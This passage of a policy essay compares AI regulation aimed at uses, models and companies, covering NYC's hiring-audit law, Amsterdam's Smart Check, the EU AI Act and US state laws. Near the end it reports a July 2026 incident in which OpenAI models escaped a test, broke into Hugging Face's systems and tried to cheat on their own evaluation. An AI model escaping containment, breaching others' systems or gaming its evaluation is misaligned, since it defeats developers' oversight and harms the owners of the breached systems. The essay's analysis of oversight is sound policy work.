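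The city left much of this to the auditors' discretion. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. The law also places its duties on employers, who mostly rent their tools from vendors that keep the training data and the program's inner workings.

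### Enforcement by complaint

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for applicants to complain. But applicants rejected by a program usually don't know that it exists, let alone how much weight the employer gave its score. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department had received few complaints. She also said that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the city had provided no new resources to fill this gap.

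The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a harsh review of this system in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), state auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. City staff had not used their formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though both were available to them.

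Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the violations the state auditors had flagged. It takes the low number of complaints as a sign of compliance, but it cannot find out whether that is wrong without asking why there are so few. Timko and Schmidt's employer sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

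The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine plans to use existing laws against AI's harms. The city now has more capacity to inspect, but a law firm's warning to its clients is not evidence that hiring has become fairer.

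The law has had some effect even without inspectors. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it had switched them off for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly the recruiters who took over make decisions, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for decisions made by people.

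The city could make the law easier to enforce without settling every hard fairness question. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a central public register, keep old audits available and use a standard format. The city could also require any employer that considers itself exempt to file a signed statement naming its tool and explaining how much weight the score carries. An inspector could then compare the statement with what recruiters do.

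### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried much harder than New York City to examine a tool in its setting. In 2019 officials began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model, along with data from its trial, and published their findings in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

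The model learned from 3,400 earlier investigations and gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. Its designers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. They defined fairness as spreading wrongful investigations evenly across groups. The city expected to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year by using Smart Check.

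The first version failed the city's own bias test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The engineers then gave less weight in training to past non-Western applicants who had made significant errors and more to Western applicants who had. This removed the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in testing. In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model while caseworkers reviewed the same files.

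| Who or what selected the cases | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

In the pilot, the model flagged more applicants than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding those who needed investigation. Some of the reversal in bias may be due to chance, because only some of the 1,600 applicants were flagged. But the city could no longer say that the model did not discriminate, and it ended the project in November 2023. It had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

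The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, had asked the city to stop more than a year before the pilot. Officials first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. They followed some of its advice, such as removing age and using fewer variables, but the members still objected to the project itself. In March 2022 the members wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

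Simple arithmetic supports their second objection. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants commit fraud, and a good model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 24 fraudulent applicants and 97 honest ones, so four out of five people under investigation would have done nothing wrong. The city could reply that Smart Check looked for serious errors of all kinds, which are more common than fraud, and that more than half of its existing investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

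The pilot's failure supports only some of the council's objections. Its members feared a discriminatory system, and the city got one. But their objection about rights would have applied equally to an accurate and unbiased model, so a pilot could neither confirm nor refute it. The project's manager thought there was "too much emotion in that group", but similar views seem to exist well beyond the council. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which benefit recipients fundamentally rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and the offer of a right to appeal raised their trust only slightly.

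Smart Check failed as a product, but the way officials governed it partly worked. They tested the model on live cases alongside human reviewers and stopped when it performed badly. They then returned to the caseworkers, whom their own analysis had found to be biased against Dutch nationals and women. The city promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times, and nobody used the measurements to fix the caseworkers' review process.

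### The US federal rules

American federal agencies must follow a broader set of rules for their own uses of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued them in 2024 under President Biden. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they covered risk assessments, transparency, safeguards and a process for waivers. The Trump administration revised the rules in 2025 but kept much of the content. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* says OMB merged the categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into a single "high-impact" category. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* reports that an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the new version a refinement of the old one.

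For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and keep people in charge of it. Agencies had until April 2026 to show that they were doing this. The rules therefore cover how a system is used as well as the model itself, but they share a weakness with New York City's. According to the definition quoted in Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency that describes a risk score as one factor among many could conclude that the safeguards don't apply. Checking that description would require watching staff use the score.

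Agencies also have to publish inventories of their AI. The combined list that the government released in December 2024 had more than 1,700 uses, and agencies had classified 227 of them, about one in eight, as affecting rights or safety. The share may be this small because so many uses are routine office tools, or because agencies took a narrow view of what affects people's rights. Readers can't tell which from the total, because the agencies classified their own systems.

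Waivers are just as hard to interpret. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular use if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. An agency with no waivers may follow every safeguard, or it may have classified so few uses as high-impact that it never needed a waiver. Waivers and inventories can help an inspector decide what to examine, but neither records how many people received wrong decisions.

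New York City has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit in August found the city still had no complete inventory of its AI and relied on agencies to report what they used. The city replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools, but that may reflect either better reporting or greater use of AI.

### Hospitals that hired nurses to answer the alerts

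Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, has better evidence that organising people around a tool helps. In its hospitals in northern California, a program called Advance Alert Monitor estimates every hour which patients on ordinary wards are likely to deteriorate within the next 12 hours. The alerts go first to specially trained nurses at another site rather than to busy ward staff. These nurses review the patient's record and, if they are worried, call a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who examines the patient and works out a plan with the doctor.

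Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals at different times, which let Escobar and colleagues compare hospital stays with and without it in a 2020 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Patients reached the alert threshold in 15,487 stays where staff could respond and in 28,462 stays at hospitals that did not yet have the system. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (confidence interval 10% to 22%).

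The researchers did not assign hospitals at random, and other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. They also had no group with the additional nurses but without the software, so the benefit can be attributed only to the combination. A 2022 study in *Nature Medicine* of a different program, which warns of sepsis, gives some reason to think that clinicians' response to an alert matters. Adams and colleagues looked at 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the program had flagged before treatment. After adjustment, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had about a 19% lower risk of dying in hospital than the others. This evidence is also only suggestive, because clinicians may have responded faster to patients who were easier to save.

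Kaiser acted voluntarily, had money for new staff and had a strong interest in keeping its patients alive. Its success shows that a well-designed organisation can benefit from a prediction, but it doesn't show that a regulator could make a reluctant employer or welfare office do the same. Hospitals also record every death, whether or not a program raised an alert. An employer never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done, and a benefits office rarely hears from people who gave up. A regulator would have to collect this missing evidence, for example by having independent reviewers re-decide a random sample of cases.

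### Can the sociotechnical approach fail a test?

Defenders of the sociotechnical approach can argue that the rules that failed were never sociotechnical enough. This is a good argument in the case of Local Law 144, which requires an audit of a hiring tool in isolation from the recruiters who use it and which employers can satisfy by reporting a ratio. In 2019, two years before New York City passed the law, Selbst and colleagues warned against treating a numerical guideline on hiring rates as the whole of discrimination law, so the city's experience counts in their favour. Sociotechnical researchers also helped expose the law's failure. One of them, Jacob Metcalf, co-wrote both the explainer for policymakers and *Null Compliance*.

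The defence is weaker for Amsterdam. The city consulted benefit recipients, changed the model in response, assessed its effect on human rights, compared it with caseworkers and tested it on real applications. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said that it had used every tool of responsible AI on a fundamentally bad idea. He suggested looking instead for people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. He may well be right, and he objected before the pilot began. But no result could count against the sociotechnical approach if people can credit it with every success and call any failed project insufficiently sociotechnical after the fact.

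Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”* that ethical failure in AI is mainly a matter of power, of whom institutions believe and when they listen. Almost any failure would fit this description, because there is usually someone whose warning came too late or was ignored. Their project in Austin, Texas, involved about 409 residents in five meetings and produced briefs that informed the city's AI policy. This is evidence of participation and influence, but not of whether the city's systems treated anyone better. They acknowledge that the results of their current national study are incomplete.

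A fair test would state the expected result beforehand. Suppose a government introduced the same benefits chatbot in 60 offices. Thirty, chosen at random, would run only the usual technical tests. The other thirty would also carry out a hazard analysis, give claimants a formal say and guarantee a review by a caseworker. After a year, independent reviewers who did not know which group each office was in would check a sample of cases, including people who had asked a question but never filed a claim. If the second group made as many mistakes as the first, and the trial was large enough to detect a worthwhile difference, that would be strong evidence against the approach for that use. If a third group that added only the caseworker review did as well as the second, the government could keep the review and drop the hazard analysis and the formal say for claimants.

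Technical governance has not passed an equivalent test either. Nobody has shown that a compute threshold prevented a particular harm, and officials rely on developers' own figures for compute, much as New York City relies on employers. Technical claims are often easier to refute, though. A meter that is supposed to count a chip's operations to within 1% has failed if it is wrong by 20%. By contrast, applying the terms "substantially assist" and "principal basis" requires observing how people work.

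New York City could soon run a more practical test. Its larger department could inspect a random selection of employers, help them correct any problems, and later compare their hiring rates for different demographic groups with those of employers it has not yet inspected. A smaller gap between groups at the inspected companies would suggest that Local Law 144 mainly lacked inspectors. If competent inspections did not narrow the gap, the fault would lie in the law's reliance on audits and publicity, and more enforcement of the same duties would not fix it.

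## Should legal duties attach to the model, the company or the use?

New York City's hiring law applies to employers based on how they use a program, whether it is a short formula or a leading language model. Lawmakers can instead attach duties to a model, usually based on its training compute, or to a company, based on its revenue or spending. The choice affects what an inspector examines. Under a use-based rule, an inspector would visit a benefits office, for example, to see what happens to claimants. Under a model-based rule, the inspector would read the developer's test results. A company-based rule would also cover the developer's security, internal experiments and management.

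### The two halves of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates both models and uses. Its rules for models cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the European Commission's guidelines include models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Developers of general-purpose models must document them for authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and summarise the training data.

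Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model because of its reach. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The use-based half bans a few practices, such as unfair scoring that threatens people's rights, and sets conditions for a longer list of high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and public benefits. The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The organisation that uses the system must put competent people in charge of it, and a public body must also assess the effects on people's rights before using it. Similar rules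 cover AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts.

If the benefits office were in Europe, a program that evaluated whether the claimant qualified would be on the high-risk list, however little compute went into it. A chatbot that only explained the rules might not be on the list, although a wrong explanation could cost her just as much. A supplier can also avoid most of the duties by concluding that its system poses no significant risk, but it must then write down its reasoning, which officials can request, and register the system. Employers in New York make a similar judgement without reporting it to anyone.

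| Part of the Act | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Chatbots must tell people they are AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
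| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed these dates in July 2026. It gives two reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that suppliers would use to comply, and national governments were late in setting up their authorities. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) adds a political motive, the Commission's wish to make European companies more competitive by reducing regulation.

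The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules only once it confirmed that standards were ready, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for fixed dates more easily, but if the standards are late again, suppliers must comply without them or legislators must postpone the rules a second time.

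The fixed dates also give suppliers a reason to launch early. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The 2024 Act limited this exemption for public authorities, whose systems had to comply by August 2030, but a private employer could keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely.

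The model rules were easier to start because they needed one enforcer and concerned relatively few companies. The high-risk rules need standards for many kinds of product and working authorities in 27 countries. This helps explain why legislators postponed only the high-risk rules, but it isn't evidence of which set of rules would prevent more harm.

### Which risks must developers assess?

The Act defines "systemic risk" broadly, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security duties. Anka Reuel, the lead author of the main technical agenda, was one of the vice-chairs.

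Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, including risks to fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, a developer goes through three steps:

1. It lists risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic.
2. It analyses their nature and sources.
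3. It decides which of them are systemic.

Only risks that pass the third step continue to the full process, in which the developer writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. A developer could therefore conclude that its model's bias against some job applicants is not systemic and skip the full process for that risk, which it cannot do for cyber offence.

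Earlier plans gave fundamental rights even less weight. In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters put them on a list for "potential consideration", together with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from more than a dozen organisations and experts, objected that this turned an investigation into a choice. The letter answers three arguments for the draft:

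| Argument for the draft | The letter's reply |
|---|---|
| Compliance is easier if the Code follows the safety frameworks that companies already use | All but one of those frameworks made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material |
| Harm to rights arises mostly in particular systems, so the companies that build those systems should deal with it | The Act gives model developers their own duties, and the way they train a model affects people's rights |
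| Systemic risks must come from the advanced abilities of the most capable models | The Act also covers risks that come from a model's reach |

Some of the lawmakers behind the Act supported the last reply. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argues that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its developer must assess all such risks, including those to fundamental rights. The lawmakers' account of their intent deserves weight, though it would not bind a court.

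The argument for attaching duties to the use has some force, because whether an applicant suffers discrimination depends partly on how the employer uses the model's answer. But a developer can give a model thousands of identical CVs under different names and check whether the rankings change. It makes little sense to leave this test to every employer, since many could not run it and none could retrain the model.

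The final Code, published in July 2025, gave the critics part of what they wanted. Developers must now consider fundamental rights when they list possible risks, but they don't have to treat risks to those rights as systemic. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS complained that the private sector's interests had prevailed over requests for stronger protection. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (August 2026), the European Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks. The AI Office, which enforces the model rules, may therefore expect more than the Code requires.

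Developers also had complaints. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticised the third draft for entrenching two of the "most problematic" categories of systemic risk while weakening transparency, and raised concerns about the effect on smaller organisations. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the final Code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. Both companies must still comply with the Act, and must show this in some other way where they did not sign the Code.

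The civil society groups were worried about discrimination and abuse, and they wanted the model's developer to address these harms. They feared that a narrower Code would leave the problem to companies further down the supply chain, which know less about how the model works. The dispute therefore doesn't divide simply into technical researchers who want rules for models and sociotechnical researchers who want rules for uses.

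### What American states have chosen

Migineishvili and colleagues note that American states had passed one AI-related law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Both use a compute threshold and a test of company size, imposing their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Duties under Colorado's law and California's SB 243 depend on how the AI is used.

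| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | Developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Document the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and users of AI for listed purposes | Manage risks, keep logs and provide human oversight | €15 million or 3%, usually whichever is higher |
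| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
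| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of technology that materially influences important decisions about people | Give notice, explain bad outcomes and offer human review | $20,000 per violation |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Tell users it is AI; respond to suicidal users; protect minors | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles California's SB 53 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. In California and New York, a developer writes its own safety framework and the state can penalise it for breaking its promises. This approach lets the rules change with the technology, but it gives a developer a reason to promise little.

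The maximum penalty per violation is a poor guide to what a company could pay in total. Colorado's consumer protection law can count each affected person as a separate violation, so failing to notify 100 job applicants could cost $2 million, twice the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. SB 243 lets injured users sue, and a popular chatbot may have millions of users.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It doesn't cover ordinary customer service programs. Operators must publish their procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, such as by referring them to a crisis line. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. The law applies to operators of any size, so a start-up that pays to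 use another company's model has the same duties as a leading developer.

Colorado passed a much broader law and had to scale it back. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and carry out annual impact assessments. The state postponed the start twice. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* recounts what followed, including a lawsuit from Elon Musk's xAI, an intervention by the Justice Department and a federal court injunction. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies had also warned that the law would drive business out of the state. President Trump had already singled it out in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes.

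Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares what remains to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 federal law that lets Americans see and correct their credit files. A company must tell people beforehand if an automated tool will help make an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the outcome and offer a meaningful human review on request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the law will apply from January 2027 unless xAI's pending challenge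 delays it.

The new Colorado law helps a person who knows that a decision went against her and has time to ask for a review. It does less about patterns that no single applicant can see but that an impact assessment might have found. As in New York City, coverage also depends on how much weight people give the tool's output. Colorado's attorney general must write rules under the law and could use them to specify what evidence a company should keep of how its staff use a tool.

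### Context instead of compute

Many critics of compute thresholds want lawmakers to focus on how models are used. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare experienced drivers taking large Ford F-150 trucks through a narrow street at 10 miles per hour with inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are clearly more dangerous, even though the trucks are more powerful. Frazier and Reddie argue that a small model in a sensitive setting can likewise do more harm than a large one in a research laboratory.

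The physics partly supports this argument. A moving vehicle's energy is proportional to its weight and to the square of its speed. If a truck weighs twice as much as a Fiat, the Fiat at 90 miles per hour still has about 40 times the energy of the truck at 10, but at equal speeds the truck has twice the energy of the Fiat. Governments accordingly regulate both vehicles and driving. Manufacturers must meet safety standards before they sell a car, and drivers of the heaviest trucks need a special licence.

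Frazier and Reddie propose to judge context partly by a model's training data. For example, a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals may do badly when a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa uses it to analyse patients' records, because the records differ from its training data. They want developers to disclose which subjects their data covers, where it came from, how old it is and how the model performs on tests for bias. An industry body or the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could then rate the model for particular uses, as the games industry rates games for different age groups. Some ratings would expire as the data aged.

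This would give the clinic a useful warning, but training data, like compute, is a property of the model, so the proposal is partly a model-based rule. It would work best for specialised models and much less well for a general-purpose model trained on much of the web, because its training data would not reveal that a benefits office had dismissed its caseworkers. Outsiders would also find the disclosures hard to check.

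Frazier and Reddie disagree with Heim over compute less than the title of their article suggests. They would keep compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses, which is close to the role Heim gives it. The EU AI Act also already contains much of the context-based regulation they want, though Europe has postponed those rules. The Act applies the label "high-risk" to sensitive uses and safety components, but Frazier and Reddie incorrectly describe it as applying that label to general-purpose systems because of their compute.

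### A few developers or countless deployers

Defenders of model-based rules point out that few companies can train a frontier model, while almost any organisation can use one. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, made this argument to Soares. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies developing the most capable models. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. If there were ten frontier developers, the safety team could assign nearly four people to each, but it could not visit even a small share of Europe's employers, banks and schools.

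Fixing a model at the source can also help everyone downstream. If a developer corrects a model that ranks CVs differently depending on the applicant's name, every employer that uses the new version benefits. But supervising a few companies works only if the regulator can challenge them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, notes how small the AI Office's unit is for the new powers it has to use. Developers employ far more engineers than the regulator does and know their models better.

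Another argument for model-based rules is that some harms are too severe to regulate only after they occur. Touzet warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. A list of regulated uses does little to stop someone who wants to build a weapon, because that person will not register the project or do an impact assessment.

Frazier and Reddie reply that thresholds could push developers to move training to countries with weaker rules, or could hold back large, low-risk models for climate science and public health. How much thresholds would hold back such models depends on what the law requires above them. A short safety test would hardly stop a climate project, but a long wait for permission might. None of the state laws in the table makes a developer wait for permission.

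### Rules for the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a third approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy research organisation. Rules for frontier AI would apply to companies that spend very heavily on AI research and development, and would cover how a company manages risk across all its work, including models it never sells. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank as a whole as well as its individual loans.

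Advocates of attaching duties to the company think that rules based on the model or the use become outdated more easily. Compute thresholds miss more models as developers learn to get the same capabilities with less training, or shift compute to inference. Lists of uses also go out of date. The EU had to add sexual deepfakes to its banned practices two years after passing the AI Act. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI is likely to remain worth watching even if its next model works completely differently.

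A company-based trigger also becomes outdated, because a small company may soon be able to do what only the largest can do today. Barnett cites estimates of technical progress that imply a company could reach today's frontier with a hundredth of the compute in one to four years. Company-based rules suit dangers that appear first at the frontier, but they are much less useful once companies with little compute can create the same dangers.

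California and New York measure companies by revenue, which is easy to check but can lag years behind a company's abilities. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would avoid the heaviest duties, whereas a test based on research spending would cover it. Legislators also have to stop a group from avoiding these duties by splitting into small companies, so California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates.

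The EU has made its system a little more company-based. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose supplier and model developer belong to the same corporate group, so one regulator can look at both the model and the product. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, such as law enforcement, and for most other organisations that use the product.

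### Two harms, three kinds of rule

Suppose two people take a freely available image model, adapt it on a home computer and sell an app that turns ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. The frontier laws don't apply, because the adaptation uses far too little compute and the company is too small. A general law on uses can miss the app as well. Colorado's law, for example, covers decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, which the app doesn't make.

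Europe's new ban does cover it. Legislators added the ban after the scandal over xAI's Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. A supplier breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to make such images, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make them with a system it sells without adequate safeguards. An organisation that uses the system breaks the rule only by using it for that purpose. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

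The ban has no compute or revenue threshold, so it applies to xAI and to the two people with the app. It can also require changes to a model, since the European Parliament and Council's list of possible safeguards includes cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse. The ban will be much harder to enforce against an anonymous seller outside Europe. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so criminal law would have to deal with a man who makes such pictures at home.

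A use-based rule would not have applied to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, because no customer was using the models yet. Stan reports that two models got out through an unknown flaw in another company's software and were trying to cheat on their own evaluation.

Europe's model-based rules fit the case better. Under the Code, which OpenAI signed, developers must assess cyber offence and loss of control, and manage risks during development as well as after release. But the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI confirmed the incident. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

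California's SB 53 shows how much reporting duties depend on definitions. Developers must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that what happened in its cybersecurity test does not meet that definition. A legislature that wants reports of near misses has to require them explicitly.

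A company-based rule could cover the decisions that made the incident possible, such as how OpenAI isolated the models and who agreed to reduce their safeguards. An inspector would not need to know beforehand which model was dangerous or how it would be used. Existing American laws only partly do this, because they mostly require a company to describe its precautions. Even Illinois's annual audits could miss a test that engineers set up after the auditor left, unless the auditor also checks who must approve such tests and whether that person has ever refused one.

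## Do the two approaches compete, or does each need the other?

An inspector who wants to know why OpenAI's models escaped from a test needs to understand both the software that isolated them and the managers who approved the test. Yet Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that technical and sociotechnical researchers have clashed over priorities and solutions, although both groups want largely the same results. They have argued over who should make decisions and which harms to fund work on. Some technical tools also create conflicts with people outside AI research, such as customers, if officials monitor their use of computing power.

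### Who should decide?

Lazar and Nelson's 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, objects to how governments and companies were setting priorities for AI safety. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, Oduro and Kneese turn this objection into requests to the US government. They want agencies to hire people trained in the humanities or social sciences without also requiring technical skills. They also want vendors to evaluate a product's social effects before an agency buys it, and social scientists to help write technical standards.

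Their best evidence comes from two crashes of self-driving cars during public testing. Federal investigators found that both cars had appropriate safety features, but the human operators rarely used them or used them hesitantly, so an engineer who inspected only the cars would have missed the cause.

Specialists have an equally good argument where the danger is technical. In Anthropic's biology tests, graders had to notice that the papers a model cited were only superficially relevant, which most sociologists or members of the public could not do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how California's SB 53 handles this need for expertise. The law lets frontier companies design their own precautions, because they hold much of the expertise, and lets public bodies check their claims. But the specialists are a small group with close ties to the industry. One of the report's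 thirteen writers has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

Some critics think that widening the definition of AI safety only causes confusion. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, told Semafor in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that it was "totally absurd" to discuss threats to civilisation and the diversity of AI-generated pictures under one name. He is right that an expert on one may know nothing about the other, which is a reason to consult different experts but not to ignore either problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, including work on bias and privacy that safety researchers have treated as marginal.

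Much of the dispute over authority is easier to resolve if officials separate estimating a risk from accepting it. When Anthropic relaxed its biology filters, virologists could have estimated how much the change would help an attacker, and vaccine researchers could have said how much the old filters had hindered their work. Neither group has special authority to decide how much extra risk everyone else should bear. An elected legislature does, but it needs the experts' estimates in a form it can use. The role of community groups is less clear. Stanford Ethics in Society, in its account of a workshop that Lazar helped organise, calls them a notable omission from AI safety work but does not say precisely what their role should be.

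California has since brought some of these people together. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for independent testing throughout a model's training and use, emergency shutdowns, and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists Alondra Nelson among the advisers. Nelson, who criticized the technical agenda, thus helped with a report that relies heavily on technical tests. The four advisers named are three professors and a former product leader at Google and Twitter, so the state did more to widen the range of disciplines than to give affected people a say.

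### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

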